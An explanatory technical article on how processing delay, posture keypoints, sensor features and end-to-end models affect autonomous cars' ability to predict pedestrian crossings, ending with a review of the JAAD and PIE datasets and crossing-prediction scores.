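A car moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m during every 100 ms of delay. Before it can brake in response to a turned head, the signal has to pass through the camera, detector, pose estimator, tracker, predictor and planner, and each step adds delay.

### Where the time goes

In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda timed a driving computer intended for production cars. It took 296 ms on average from the front camera's exposure to a finished plan, within a budget of 350 ms. The computer starts work on a new set of readings every 100 ms, so it may not begin processing something that happens just after an exposure until up to 100 ms later.

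The car then has to act on the plan. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, a 2026 study of a remotely driven vehicle, estimates a delay of about 270 ms between a steering command and the resulting movement. The table adds these figures together.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next exposure | 50 ms on average | 0.7 m |
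| Exposure to finished plan | 296 ms | 4.1 m |
| Control and actuation | about 270 ms | 3.8 m |
| Total | about 620 ms | 8.6 m |

The total is slightly more than the half-second in the earlier stopping-distance examples. It is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different vehicles and brakes may respond faster than steering.

In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured the delay in the separate stages on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. They left out the camera's delay and the time the brakes or wheels take to move.

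| Stage | Average | Slowest 1% take at least |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 158 ms |
| Localisation | 31 ms | 91 ms |
| Perception, including detection and tracking | 281 ms | 521 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 267 ms |
| Whole chain | 522 ms | 1,037 ms |

Passing data between programs took 369 of the 522 ms. He and Shi estimate that letting the programs share memory would cut the average to 290 ms. If the system produces ten plans a second, the slowest one in a hundred comes up about every ten seconds, and a car doing 50 km/h travels 14 m during a delay of 1,037 ms.

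Neither system's published timings include a separate pose estimator. A pose estimator that crops each person out of the image has to wait for the detector to find them, which adds to the total processing time. Processing time also depends on the scene, the amount of data and whatever else the computer is running, according to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Saito and colleagues took their measurements in stationary, defined scenarios and expect more variation on the road, partly because some steps take longer when there are more objects. The software could therefore run more slowly at a busy crossing, where it has many people to track.

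### Why one frame is not enough

A single image can show that someone's head points towards the road, but not whether they have just turned it or have been facing that way for a minute. Someone with a lifted foot could be stepping out or just shifting their weight. The software has to compare several frames to tell the difference.

In the usual research protocol, a model receives 16 frames, which span 0.53 s. A car doing 50 km/h travels 7.4 m in that time. Li and colleagues at Waymo forecast crossings from 3D keypoints using two seconds of history, in which the same car would travel 28 m.

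The car has to wait for the full window only when a person first comes into view. Once the window is full, the car can drop the oldest frame, add the newest and make a new prediction each time. In the earlier example of someone hidden behind a parked van, the sensors had a clear view only from 5 m away. At 30 km/h, the car would cover 4.4 m of that while collecting 16 frames.

A window also dilutes recent changes. If a person turned their head 0.2 s ago, only six of the 16 frames show the turn. Vinkestijn and You give their vision-language model every second frame, so about three of its eight images would show it. A network can learn to give recent frames more weight, but it would rely on fewer measurements and be more sensitive to errors in them.

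A pedestrian starts to lean about 0.8 s before the ankle lifts for the first step. With the 620 ms delay in the first table, a car that recognised the lean from its first frame would begin to brake about 0.2 s before the foot left the ground. If the car needed 0.53 s of frames showing the lean, it would begin to brake about 0.35 s after the foot left the ground. That is still earlier than if it waited for the foot to lift, which would delay braking until about 0.6 s after the lift.

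### What smoothing costs

Estimates of orientation jitter as boxes do, so smoothing them also adds delay. Suppose that each estimate of a person's head direction is typically wrong by 20°, and that the errors are independent. Averaging n frames divides the typical error by √n. During a steady turn, the average lags behind the true direction by (n − 1) / 2 frames. At ten frames a second, this gives:

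| Frames averaged | Typical error | Lag during a turn | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | none | 0 m |
| 4 | 10° | 0.15 s | 2.1 m |
| 16 | 5° | 0.75 s | 10.4 m |

If errors are independent from frame to frame, halving the error by averaging takes four times as many frames. But a hood or a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause a similar one in the next, so averaging removes less of the error for the same lag. Processing 30 frames a second shortens the lag for a given number of frames, but neighbouring frames are more alike, so each adds less information.

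A filter that also estimates how fast the head is turning can reduce the lag, much as a tracker uses velocity to keep up with someone walking. It still lags at the start of a turn, because it needs a few frames to detect that the turn has begun.

### Two hundred people at a crossing

Waymo says its cars often encounter up to hundreds of pedestrians at a single intersection. If a pose estimator crops each person and takes 2 ms per crop, it needs 20 ms for ten people and 400 ms for 200. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m in 400 ms.

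Batching reduces this by processing many crops at once. A graphics processor (GPU) does the same calculation on many inputs in parallel, so 32 crops can take little longer than one if they fit within its capacity. Beyond that, the time grows with the number of people. The system also has to wait for the whole batch to finish before it gets the result for the person at the kerb. Splitting the crops between two GPUs shortens the queue, but it can't make a single crop faster. *Chanakya* (2021) notes that extra GPUs likewise let a detector handle more frames without shortening the time each one takes.

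Smaller crops help more directly. Crops of 200 people contain as many pixels as six full 1,920 × 1,080 images if each crop is 256 × 256 pixels, but less than a quarter of one image if each is 48 × 48. In the Waymo tests described earlier, crops that small reduced accuracy mainly at the wrists.

Another approach is to run one large network over the whole scene once, then run a small network on the resulting features for each person, so most of the computation doesn't depend on the size of the crowd. But these shared features may lack the necessary detail, as Ye and colleagues found when they estimated keypoints from the features their detector used to draw boxes.

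A car could also run its best pose estimator only on people near its path and track everyone else as a bounding box. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.6 m in four seconds, so the limit could be about 6 m for walkers. Runners and children on scooters can reach the path from farther away, so the limit would have to depend on speed. Selecting people by position is safer than selecting those the software predicts will cross, because a wrong prediction would keep it from looking closely at the people it had misjudged. Waymo says that its cars generate keypoints for all nearby road users, which avoids the selection problem but makes the computation needed for each person matter more.

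### A cheap predictor and an expensive one

Predicting from keypoints takes little compute. Li and colleagues' predictor processed 32 pedestrians in 4.7 ms, or about 0.15 ms per person, on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. At that speed, 200 people would take seven batches and 33 ms.

The 4.7 ms covers only the predictor. The researchers took the keypoints from a separate model, which inferred the joints from lidar points. The total time would also include detecting and tracking each person and estimating their joints in every frame. Waymo says its keypoint system runs on board in real time with low latency, but gives no number.

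Vinkestijn and You's vision-language model needs far more computation. It has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) and runs on an H100, a data-centre GPU with 93 GB of memory. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 64 GB. To stay within the remaining memory, the researchers shrank every video frame to 336 × 336 pixels. A head 7 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame would then be about one pixel wide, losing much of the detail that the model needs to judge head direction.

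Each prompt also covers only one marked pedestrian, so querying the model about 20 people in turn would take a second even at 50 ms per answer. A smaller model may be enough, since replacing the larger model with an 8-billion-parameter one barely changed the combined system's accuracy.

Vinkestijn and You save some time by asking the model for a single word and reading its probabilities for "yes" and "no". Longer answers take longer because language models generate text one token, or word fragment, at a time. The planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) took 43 ms without text and 102 ms with ten tokens, so each token added about 6 ms. At that rate, an explanation of 100 tokens would add 0.6 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 m.

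In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed a range of driving models on the same workstation GPU. Conventional networks took 63 to 85 ms per frame, while models that include a language model or generate video took 0.49 to 4.1 s. These times cover only computation. In a real vehicle, one of the slower models took 1.03 s to compute a plan, but the plan was ready only 1.50 s after the camera read its newest frame. Most of the extra time was spent converting and transferring images.

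### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 run a fast driving model continuously and a slower, more capable one alongside it. Waymo calls its version "Think Fast and Think Slow". Its fast part is the sensor-fusion network described earlier, and a vision-language model handles scenes that need more complex reasoning. According to ServeTheHome's 2026 report from the Hot Chips conference, Waymo built its in-car chip for the fast part and gives the vision-language model tasks that can tolerate more delay.

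Reasoning and choosing actions don't have to run at the same rate. *AutoMoT* (2026) takes 117 ms when it reasons and chooses an action together, and 37 ms when it reuses the results of earlier reasoning. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li et al., 2026) similarly lets the part that chooses actions reuse a language model's stored internal results.

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a slow model and a fast planner on separate GPUs. The slow model has 2 billion parameters and learned from video how traffic scenes develop. It updates its summary of the scene once a second, and each update takes 942 ms. The fast planner has 0.3 billion parameters and makes a decision in 110 ms. It combines the latest finished summary with new images from every camera, which a small network encodes in under 20 ms.

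A summary is between 1.0 and 1.9 s old when the planner uses it. Wang and colleagues compensate by training the slow model to anticipate the next two seconds. That should work for a bus that keeps moving, but if a pedestrian turned their head half a second ago, the turn appears only in the fast planner's images. The system therefore still needs a fast way to detect body cues. The slow model is better suited to things that change slowly, such as a school entrance, a marked crossing or a group waiting at a bus stop.

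Other researchers avoid running two models at once. The model in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) chooses for each scene whether to reason at length. It took 430 ms on average, compared with 402 ms for always answering directly and 520 ms for always reasoning. Its plans were also more accurate than with either fixed setting, possibly because reasoning at length about simple scenes sometimes led the model to identify risks that weren't there. *FlashDrive* (2026) instead speeds up a single driving model with 10 billion parameters, cutting its time from 717 to 151 ms on one workstation GPU with little loss of accuracy.

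How much delay a car can tolerate depends on what is late. In simulation, Huang and colleagues gave driving models a 500 ms deadline and made the car repeat its last command whenever a plan missed it. One leading model collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When they instead froze the camera images for up to three seconds but kept the car's speed and position up to date, collisions stayed near their normal rate. Cars tolerated less delay in the tests in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), completing at least 92% of routes with up to 100 ms of added delay but at most 8% with 200 ms.

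A car can follow a lane using a frozen, slightly old image because the lane hasn't moved and the car can account for its own movement. It probably can't read pedestrians' body cues this way, because measuring its own speed doesn't reveal that a person has just looked up from their phone.

### Scoring the answer when it arrives

Most tests of perception compare a system's output for a frame with the truth for that same frame, however long the system took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) instead proposes scoring the system's most recent finished output, at each moment, against the true state of the world at that moment. A slow system is therefore scored on an old output until its next one is ready.

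Suppose a camera records a frame every 33 ms and a detector takes 80 ms:

1. The detector starts on the frame from 0 ms and finishes at 80 ms. The test first uses this answer for the frame at 100 ms.
2. The detector then takes the newest frame available, from 67 ms, and finishes at 160 ms. The test uses that answer for the frames at 167, 200 and 233 ms, by which time it is 166 ms out of date.
3. At 160 ms the newest frame is from 133 ms. If the detector waits 7 ms for the next one, it finishes at 247 ms instead of 240 ms. Both times are early enough for the frame at 267 ms, but the answer is based on an image 33 ms newer.

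This is why the researchers found that a system can sometimes do better by briefly sitting idle.

Average precision for detecting objects in street video fell from 38.0 to 6.2 when streaming evaluation took the delay into account. Tracking the objects, forecasting their positions and scheduling the work better raised it to 17.8. Simulating unlimited GPUs raised it only to 20.3. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) explains that a detector has an easier task if it finishes before the next frame arrives, because its answer is then always exactly one frame late and it can learn to predict the next frame.

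In *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 3D boxes. StreamPETR, a camera-based detector, processed 26 frames a second on a desktop GPU and scored 39.1. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, it processed 2.1 frames a second and scored 29.9. The researchers then used their own detector to test different ways of compensating for the delay on the Jetson. The heading errors are averages over all object types, converted from radians.

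| While the next answer is being computed | Average precision | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last boxes where they were | 30.4 | 26.4° |
| Move the boxes at constant velocity | 33.1 | 25.1° |
| Move the boxes along learned forecasts | 35.3 | 24.6° |

Forecasting made up for much more of the loss in detection score than of the increase in heading error. Moving a box forward corrects its position but doesn't show that someone has started to turn.

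Li, Wang and Ramanan's method works for any task that software performs on single frames, so researchers could also use it to score estimates of head direction. A slow system would lose no accuracy on a person who kept looking the same way. Its delay would cause errors when people had turned their heads since the last processed frame, and those are the changes a car approaching a kerb most needs to detect.

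## Do forecasts improve when a car uses more than boxes?

Estimating posture takes computing time and delays braking, so a car should only do it if the forecasts get better. In 2023, Li and colleagues at Waymo tested this by adding each pedestrian's 3D keypoints to a forecaster that used tracks and a map, then measuring the difference on the company's own recordings.

### The 2023 keypoint experiment

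The researchers started from *TNT*, the forecaster that scores many possible end points and draws a path to the likeliest ones. Their version received two seconds of history at ten frames a second and predicted the next four seconds:

1. One network summarises the pedestrian's track.
2. Another processes the keypoints, which a separate pose estimator has inferred from lidar points. It links each joint to its neighbours along the bones and to the same joint in the frames before and after. It can therefore learn patterns over time, such as a knee rising as the shoulders move forward.
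3. An attention network relates both summaries to the road layout and the tracks of other road users.
4. One output gives the probability that the person is crossing, and another gives several possible paths.

The crossing output estimates whether the person is crossing now, not whether they will cross later. About 70% of the test samples showed people who weren't crossing, so a model that always answered "not crossing" would have been about 70% accurate.

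During training, the keypoint network also had three extra exercises:

- **Jigsaw:** The software cut the 20 frames into four pieces and shuffled them, and the network had to work out which of the 24 possible orders it had received. The researchers kept the centre of the body fixed, so the network couldn't find the answer from how far the person had moved.
- **Joint prediction:** The network had to predict where each joint would be over the next four seconds.
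- **Matching:** The network had to produce similar summaries for two shuffled copies of the same person's movement, and different summaries for different people.

The researchers trained on about two million samples and tested on 918,049. The table gives the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths (minADE), and the distance between their end points (minFDE).

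| Inputs and training | Crossing accuracy | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks and map, learning paths only | | 0.404 m | 0.703 m |
| Tracks and map, learning crossing and paths | 95.9% | 0.418 m | 0.733 m |
| Keypoints added, learning crossing only | 96.0% | | |
| Keypoints added, learning paths only | | 0.397 m | 0.704 m |
| Keypoints added, learning both | 96.3% | 0.382 m | 0.682 m |
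| Keypoints, both tasks, jigsaw | 97.9% | 0.392 m | 0.685 m |
| Keypoints, both tasks, jigsaw and joint prediction | 97.8% | 0.384 m | 0.665 m |
| Keypoints, both tasks, all three exercises | 98.0% | 0.373 m | 0.638 m |

The full model's average path error was 3.1 cm lower than the original forecaster's, and its final error was 6.5 cm lower. Crossing accuracy rose from 95.9% to 98.0%, which halved the share of wrong answers.

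Keypoints alone contributed little of this improvement. When the models learned to predict only paths, adding keypoints cut the average error by 0.7 cm and barely changed the final error. A model with keypoints that learned to predict only crossing did barely better than the track-only model. The researchers give one score for each version, so differences this small could be due to chance in training.

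Learning to recognise crossings as well as predict paths made the track-only model's paths 1.4 cm worse on average, but made the paths of the model with keypoints 1.5 cm better. The researchers suggest that the tasks complement each other, because recognising a crossing depends more on posture and the road, while predicting a path depends more on past movement and other road users. Keypoints improved the predicted paths by 0.7 cm when both models learned only paths, and by 3.6 cm when both learned the two tasks.

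Most of the improvement in recognising crossings came from the jigsaw exercise. Wrong answers fell from 3.7% to 2.1%. Predicted paths became 1 cm less accurate, but the other two exercises more than made up for that. All three exercises need keypoints, so their effect can't be completely separated from that of the keypoints. The skeletons probably contained useful information that ordinary training mostly missed.

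Estimates from the published precision and F1 scores suggest that the track-only model wrongly classified about 32,000 samples as crossing and missed about 6,400 real crossings, while the full model wrongly classified about 17,000 and missed about 2,400.

Keypoints alone did better in a path-prediction test on 51,945 samples from a public Waymo dataset. They cut the average error from 24.9 to 23.9 cm and the final error from 49.4 to 45.1 cm. Adding the extra exercises cut these errors further, to 23.7 and 44.2 cm. This dataset has no map, so posture may have supplied some of the information that a map would have given. The errors are lower than on the company's own data because human annotators drew the boxes, which made the tracks less noisy.

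### Small averages and large changes in single cases

The 3 cm average improvement is probably concentrated in a few pedestrians. If it were spread evenly, no car would drive differently. For example, if posture changes the forecast for 2% of pedestrians and cuts their average error from 2 m to 0.5 m, the average error over everyone falls by 0.02 × 1.5 m, or 3 cm. Most of the others are walking steadily or standing still, so their tracks already give good forecasts.

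Li and colleagues show two cases in which keypoints changed the estimated probability of crossing a great deal:

| What the person was doing | Without keypoints | With keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Bending down on the road to pick something up | 0.521 | 0.203 |
| Finishing a wave and starting to turn in the crossing direction | 0.288 | 0.608 |

With a threshold of 0.5, adding keypoints would have corrected the model's errors about both people. The researchers say that in the first case, the model without keypoints relied heavily on whether the person was on the road. In the second, the turn was visible in the skeleton before it was visible in the track. In a third example, a person was waiting at an intersection with both legs straight. The original forecaster kept predicting that they would walk forward, while the version with keypoints predicted an almost stationary path.

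The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the benefit, and they don't say how often keypoints made a forecast worse. The drop in both false alarms and missed crossings suggests that keypoints mostly improved the forecasts. A planner would still have to treat the person bending down in the road as an obstacle, because a lower probability of crossing only means that they are likely to stay there.

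The baseline in this experiment dates from 2020. Waymo has since built much larger forecasters, and keypoints might correct a smaller or larger share of their errors, so the 2023 figures don't show how much keypoints would add to a current system.

### Giving the forecaster sensor features

A skeleton leaves out the phone in someone's hand and the bus they are waiting for, so researchers tried giving forecasting models learned features, or embeddings, computed from the camera or lidar data. Engineers then don't have to decide in advance which details, such as head direction, matter.

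The large public datasets for motion forecasting mostly left out sensor data because it took too much storage. *WOMD-LiDAR* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023) added lidar recordings to more than 100,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using compression to reduce them from about 20 terabytes to about 2.3.

To test the data, they added lidar features to Wayformer, the attention-based forecaster described earlier:

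1. A network that had already learned to detect objects processes the lidar points. The researchers lowered its confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so that it also passed on objects it was unsure about.
2. For each detected object, the forecaster receives 128 learned numbers along with the box's position and size and a score for how likely it is to be a real object.
3. A small network condenses all the objects in the scene, up to 140 per frame, into ten summaries.
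4. Wayformer uses these summaries alongside the usual tracks, map and traffic lights.

For pedestrians, the average error over eight seconds was 0.54 m with or without lidar. Adding lidar lowered the miss rate, the share of cases in which none of the six predicted paths came close enough to the true one, from 11% to 10%. A score that rewards putting the most weight on the right path rose from 0.35 to 0.37. Forecasts for vehicles improved by about as much, and results for cyclists were mixed.

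The design gave posture little chance to help. The detector was trained to find objects and draw boxes around them, and the researchers didn't adjust it for forecasting. Ye and colleagues had found that features trained this way lose much of the detail needed to locate joints. Ten summaries for a whole street also leave little room to describe how one person is standing. But when Chen and colleagues tried 20 summaries, the overall results were slightly worse, so the small number of summaries wasn't the only limit.

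Mu and colleagues used richer features in *MoST*. Their software divides the scene into detected road users, other objects and 10 m squares of ground, and describes each part using a general image network trained on a huge and varied set of pictures. For a pedestrian, it finds where each lidar point on the person falls in the camera picture, takes the image features there, and combines them into one list of numbers.

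Adding these features to Wayformer cut the average error from 58.3 to 54.9 cm in one version and to 52.3 cm in another. The second version was worse at giving the most weight to the right path. The scores are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the benefit for pedestrians alone is unknown. Removing the features for detected road users raised the error by only 0.4 cm, while removing those for other objects raised it by 1.7 cm.

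The features for road users may have added so little partly because the image features are coarse. The image network divides each picture into a grid of 64 × 64 cells, so each cell is 30 pixels wide for a 1,920-pixel-wide camera image covering 60°. A person 40 m away is about 23 pixels wide and 78 pixels tall, which is less than one cell wide and less than three cells tall. Their head is a quarter of a cell wide. A cell's features can hold some detail about what is inside it, but combining the features over the whole body mixes the head with the legs.

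Another version used only cameras and shrank each picture to 512 pixels across, which would leave about two pixels for the same head. It still beat a stronger baseline by 1 cm. At that distance, the improvement more likely came from the surroundings, since two pixels can hardly show gaze or head direction.

Sensor features also help when the detector misses someone. Mu and colleagues randomly deleted half the boxes, and their forecaster still did about as well as the original Wayformer did with every box. A person at the kerb who has no box can still appear in the features for other objects. That may matter more for safety than a slightly better forecast for someone the car has already detected.

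### End-to-end driving models in 2026

A forecaster that uses sensor features still predicts what each person will do, but an end-to-end driving model can skip that step and output only the car's own path or controls.

Waymo has built a research model of this kind, EMMA. It is based on Google's Gemini, a large model that handles text and images. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows that EMMA takes camera images and text, such as the command "turn left", and outputs the car's future positions. It can also output objects and road layouts. But Waymo's researchers found that its spatial reasoning was poor and it needed too much computation. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single-network design like EMMA was "wildly inadequate" for operating driverless cars safely at scale.

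Waymo's cars combine the two approaches by using both the fast network and the vision-language model described earlier. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear road, the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo lists objects among the fast network's outputs, and Tsui's 2026 diagram of the system also includes predictions for other road users.

Waymo's cars therefore still produce boxes. The company says the cars also produce keypoints, but it doesn't mention keypoints, posture or gaze when it describes its current model. The network that plans the car's path may have keypoints among its inputs, or the embeddings may have replaced them.

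Tesla (2026) described its system as "pixels-to-actuation" when announcing a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software. In the talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described one large network that takes in camera video, navigation information, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla was using this approach in driverless taxis in three Texas cities and in supervised driving software on 1.3 million cars.

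Tesla's network can still produce boxes. Elluswamy says engineers use its extra outputs, including detected vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, to find out why the car made a mistake. Tesla's undated recruiting page, *AI & Robotics*, also lists object detection among its networks' tasks. Neither source mentions keypoints.

Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, also uses one large network. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed when an interviewer summarized the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic neural network in between. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram also shows a separate safety component, whose workings the company hasn't explained.

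Some research models that plan directly from sensor data also represent individual objects. *A Collaborative Multi-Modality Interaction for VLA-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains its network to detect 3D objects and map the road before training it to plan a path. The planner in *Mind the Privileged-to-Camera Gap* (2026) computes a fixed number of "actor slots" from camera images. Each slot holds learned features and an estimated position for one road user, and the planner uses only the highest-scoring slots. The features could include posture, but the training labels for the slots describe which road users are present and how they move.

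### Do end-to-end models use body cues?

A network that receives camera video gets every body cue that the images capture, but it may not use them. In the Waymo experiment, even a network given complete skeletons made little use of them until the researchers added training tasks that depended on limb movement.

End-to-end training gives a much weaker signal about posture. In Elluswamy's example, a car with seven cameras and 30 seconds of history gives the network about two billion pieces of input, which it must turn into two outputs, steering and acceleration. The network could easily learn a false connection, such as braking when tree branches move. If it learns from human driving, a pedestrian's glance affects its training only when the driver reacted to it, and drivers often don't need to react because most people who look at the road don't step out. The extra outputs can provide more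 training signal, but detecting vehicles or road boundaries doesn't require working out where a pedestrian is looking.

The companies' evidence is mostly examples. Elluswamy showed a Tesla waiting for some chickens to cross a road, including one that lagged behind, and said that the car had understood the birds' intent. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he cites judging whether animals intend to cross or stay put as an example of something hard to program by hand. The car behaved sensibly, but the video doesn't show whether it understood the birds' intent or had learned to wait for any animals near its path without using their posture.

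A better test would change only the body cue and keep the person's position, the traffic and the car's speed the same. An engineer could edit a recorded scene so that a person at the kerb faces the road instead of the shops, then compare the car's plans for the original and edited versions.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, but on the presence of pedestrians, not their posture. The small research model in the study plans a path from one front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route command. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. This makes each entry, or feature, easier to connect to something recognisable.

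Gagvani and colleagues edited the images to add pedestrians or stop signs, or to turn green lights red, and recorded which features changed. They then increased those features one at a time and measured whether the model braked harder. Across all three kinds of edit, braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. They conclude that some features that respond to the image's content don't translate cleanly into braking.

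The researchers also measured how much the model's internal features depended on each input. About two thirds of the variation came from the route command and the car's own motion alone. That share depends partly on which commands and motions they compared, but the result illustrates how a driving model can perform well on recorded drives while relying heavily on what the car was already doing.

This small model is a poor guide to how Tesla's or Waymo's systems handle posture. It receives a single image, so it can't detect that someone has just turned their head, and it shrinks and crops that image to 512 × 512 pixels. The editing method would work on larger models too, but neither Waymo's description of its model nor Elluswamy's talk includes a test in which only a pedestrian's posture or gaze changes.

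### Checking and simulating without boxes

If a car that uses a chain of modules passes too close to someone at a kerb, engineers can look for the cause by checking each module's output. They may find that the detector missed the person, or that the predictor gave a low probability to a crossing. Understanding AI describes the same advantage in Waymo's model, where engineers know what each part should do and can test it separately. Mu and colleagues say the internal numbers of a fully end-to-end system are much harder to inspect.

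Elluswamy answers that engineers can add as many extra outputs as they want to an end-to-end network. If the car drives towards a blocked road, they can check whether the network's description of the scene included the blockage. This works well when the description is wrong. If the description is right and the car still does the wrong thing, the fault lies somewhere between the description and the driving output, and the check doesn't show where. For example, a network could correctly identify that a pedestrian was looking at their phone but not use that fact to steer.

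Keypoints are easier to check than embeddings. An engineer can draw the skeleton over the camera image, see whether the head points the wrong way, and measure the error if there is a label. If gaze or posture is represented only in an embedding, the engineer has to train another network to extract it. Even if that works, it shows only that the embedding contains the information, not that the planner uses it.

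Simulation also becomes harder, because the generated images and lidar points have to change correctly when the simulated car brakes or swerves. Tesla trains a network to generate video from all eight cameras, given the previous video and the car's actions. In one recording Elluswamy showed, a car running an earlier version of the software passed close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software, and the car left more room.

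*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a similar tool that generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene with text prompts, driving inputs or a different layout. Waymo also generates the sensor data from a compact description of the scene, including its road users. This keeps some of the convenience of boxes, because an engineer can edit the description and the generator produces the images.

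Body cues are a weak point of this method if the description gives a pedestrian's path but not their posture or head movements, because the generator then has to make them up. If a simulated person steps off the kerb without leaning forward or checking the traffic, a driving model trained on the scene could learn that posture gives no warning. If everyone who crosses turns their head first, the model could learn to rely too much on that cue and fail to slow for someone who steps out while looking at a phone. Waymo hasn't said how detailed its descriptions of pedestrians are. Engineers could test whether its simulated pedestrians are realistic enough by comparing how often people look before crossing in generated scenes and in real recordings, using the same head-direction detector on both.

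## How well can models predict that a pedestrian will cross?

The model in the Waymo keypoint experiment detected whether someone was crossing at that moment, but to stop comfortably, a car needs to predict the crossing before the person's first step. Most public research on predicting crossings uses two dashcam video datasets, JAAD and PIE, so the published scores depend on what those videos contain and how researchers turn them into test cases.

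### Two datasets and one protocol

JAAD consists of 346 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long. Researchers use it in two versions. JAAD-beh covers only the people whose behaviour annotators labelled, and 62% of them cross (402 of 648). JAAD-all adds the other people in view, which lowers the share to 19% (490 of 2,580). PIE has more than six hours of continuous footage and 1,842 annotated pedestrians, of whom 28% cross. These counts come from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022). PIE also records the car's speed from its on-board diagnostics, while JAAD has only labels such as "decelerating" or "moving fast".

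Most researchers follow a protocol from 2021:

1. They find the event. For someone who crosses in front of the car, this is the frame in which the crossing starts. For anyone else, it is the last frame in which the person is visible.
2. They cut out windows of 16 frames (0.53 s) that end one to two seconds before the event. Neighbouring windows overlap by 80%, so one person can supply about ten.
3. The model receives a window and outputs the probability that the person will cross.

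Because the sequences overlap, the data include fewer pedestrians than sequences. If each pedestrian supplied ten, PIE's 4,770 training sequences would show fewer than 500 people.

The first step may also make the task easier than it is on the road. People who don't cross usually leave the frame because the car drives past them, so in their last windows the car is probably moving and the person is near the edge of the image. A model can learn that pattern without learning how people prepare to cross.

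Researchers mostly report F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted crossers who do cross) and recall R (the share of crossers the model identifies) as 2PR / (P + R). A model that always predicts "crossing" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of pedestrians who cross, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is about 0.43 on PIE, 0.32 on JAAD-all and 0.77 on JAAD-beh, so a model with an F1 of 0.79 on JAAD-beh is hardly better than one that always predicts "crossing".

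### Judged intention and later action

Of the two datasets, only PIE has usable intention labels, which average the viewers' judgements. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* compares those judgements with what people did:

| | Crossed in front of the car | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to want to cross | 519 | 894 |
| Judged not to want to cross | none listed | 429 |

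Nearly everyone who crossed had seemed to want to, but seeming to want to cross was a poor predictor of crossing. Only 37% of the people who seemed to want to cross did so in front of the car. The viewers also disagreed about some people, and Rasouli and Kotseruba put 220 pedestrians (12%) in an "unsure" group because their average scores fell in the middle third of the scale.

Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *PIE*, trained a model to reproduce viewers' judgements of whether a pedestrian wanted to cross, and it reached 79% accuracy. But the viewers judged that 77% of the pedestrians in the dataset wanted to cross, so always answering "yes" would score nearly as well if the test portion has a similar share.

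Predicting intention and predicting action also seem to depend on different evidence. When Rasouli and Kotseruba trained four models on both tasks, the two that used images of the pedestrian estimated intention more consistently. The best model for predicting crossings in PIE relied mainly on how the person and the car were moving. This fits the definitions, since traffic affects whether a person steps out in the next two seconds but not whether they want to reach a shop.

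The same experiment showed that a model's estimate for one pedestrian can change from window to window. One of the motion-based models, PedFormer, estimated intention correctly in 72% of windows, averaged over pedestrians. Its score fell to 55% when a pedestrian counted as correct only if the model was right in every window. A car that responded to each new estimate would brake and release several times for the same person.

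Viewers can sometimes recognise an intention before the movement begins. *PSI*, a newer dataset, tracks how viewers' judgements about each pedestrian change through a clip and includes their written reasons. *When Do They Cross?* (2025) compared the judgements of 24 viewers with the actions of pedestrians in 111 cases from that dataset. For people who were already walking and went on to cross, the viewers' average judgement became clear about one second before the action. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time. For people who slowed down or hesitated, the judgement did not reliably become clear in advance. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant overall.

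### Four kinds of predictor

Recurrent models process the frames in order and keep a running summary. *MTF-Net* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps three: one for the skeleton, with the latest box added; one for an enlarged image crop around the person; and one for a map of the scene showing depth and types of object. An attention step gives more weight to the informative frames, and gates control how much of each summary reaches the final prediction. The F1 on PIE was 0.83 with boxes and skeletons alone, 0.87 with the crops added, and 0.90 with the scene added as well.

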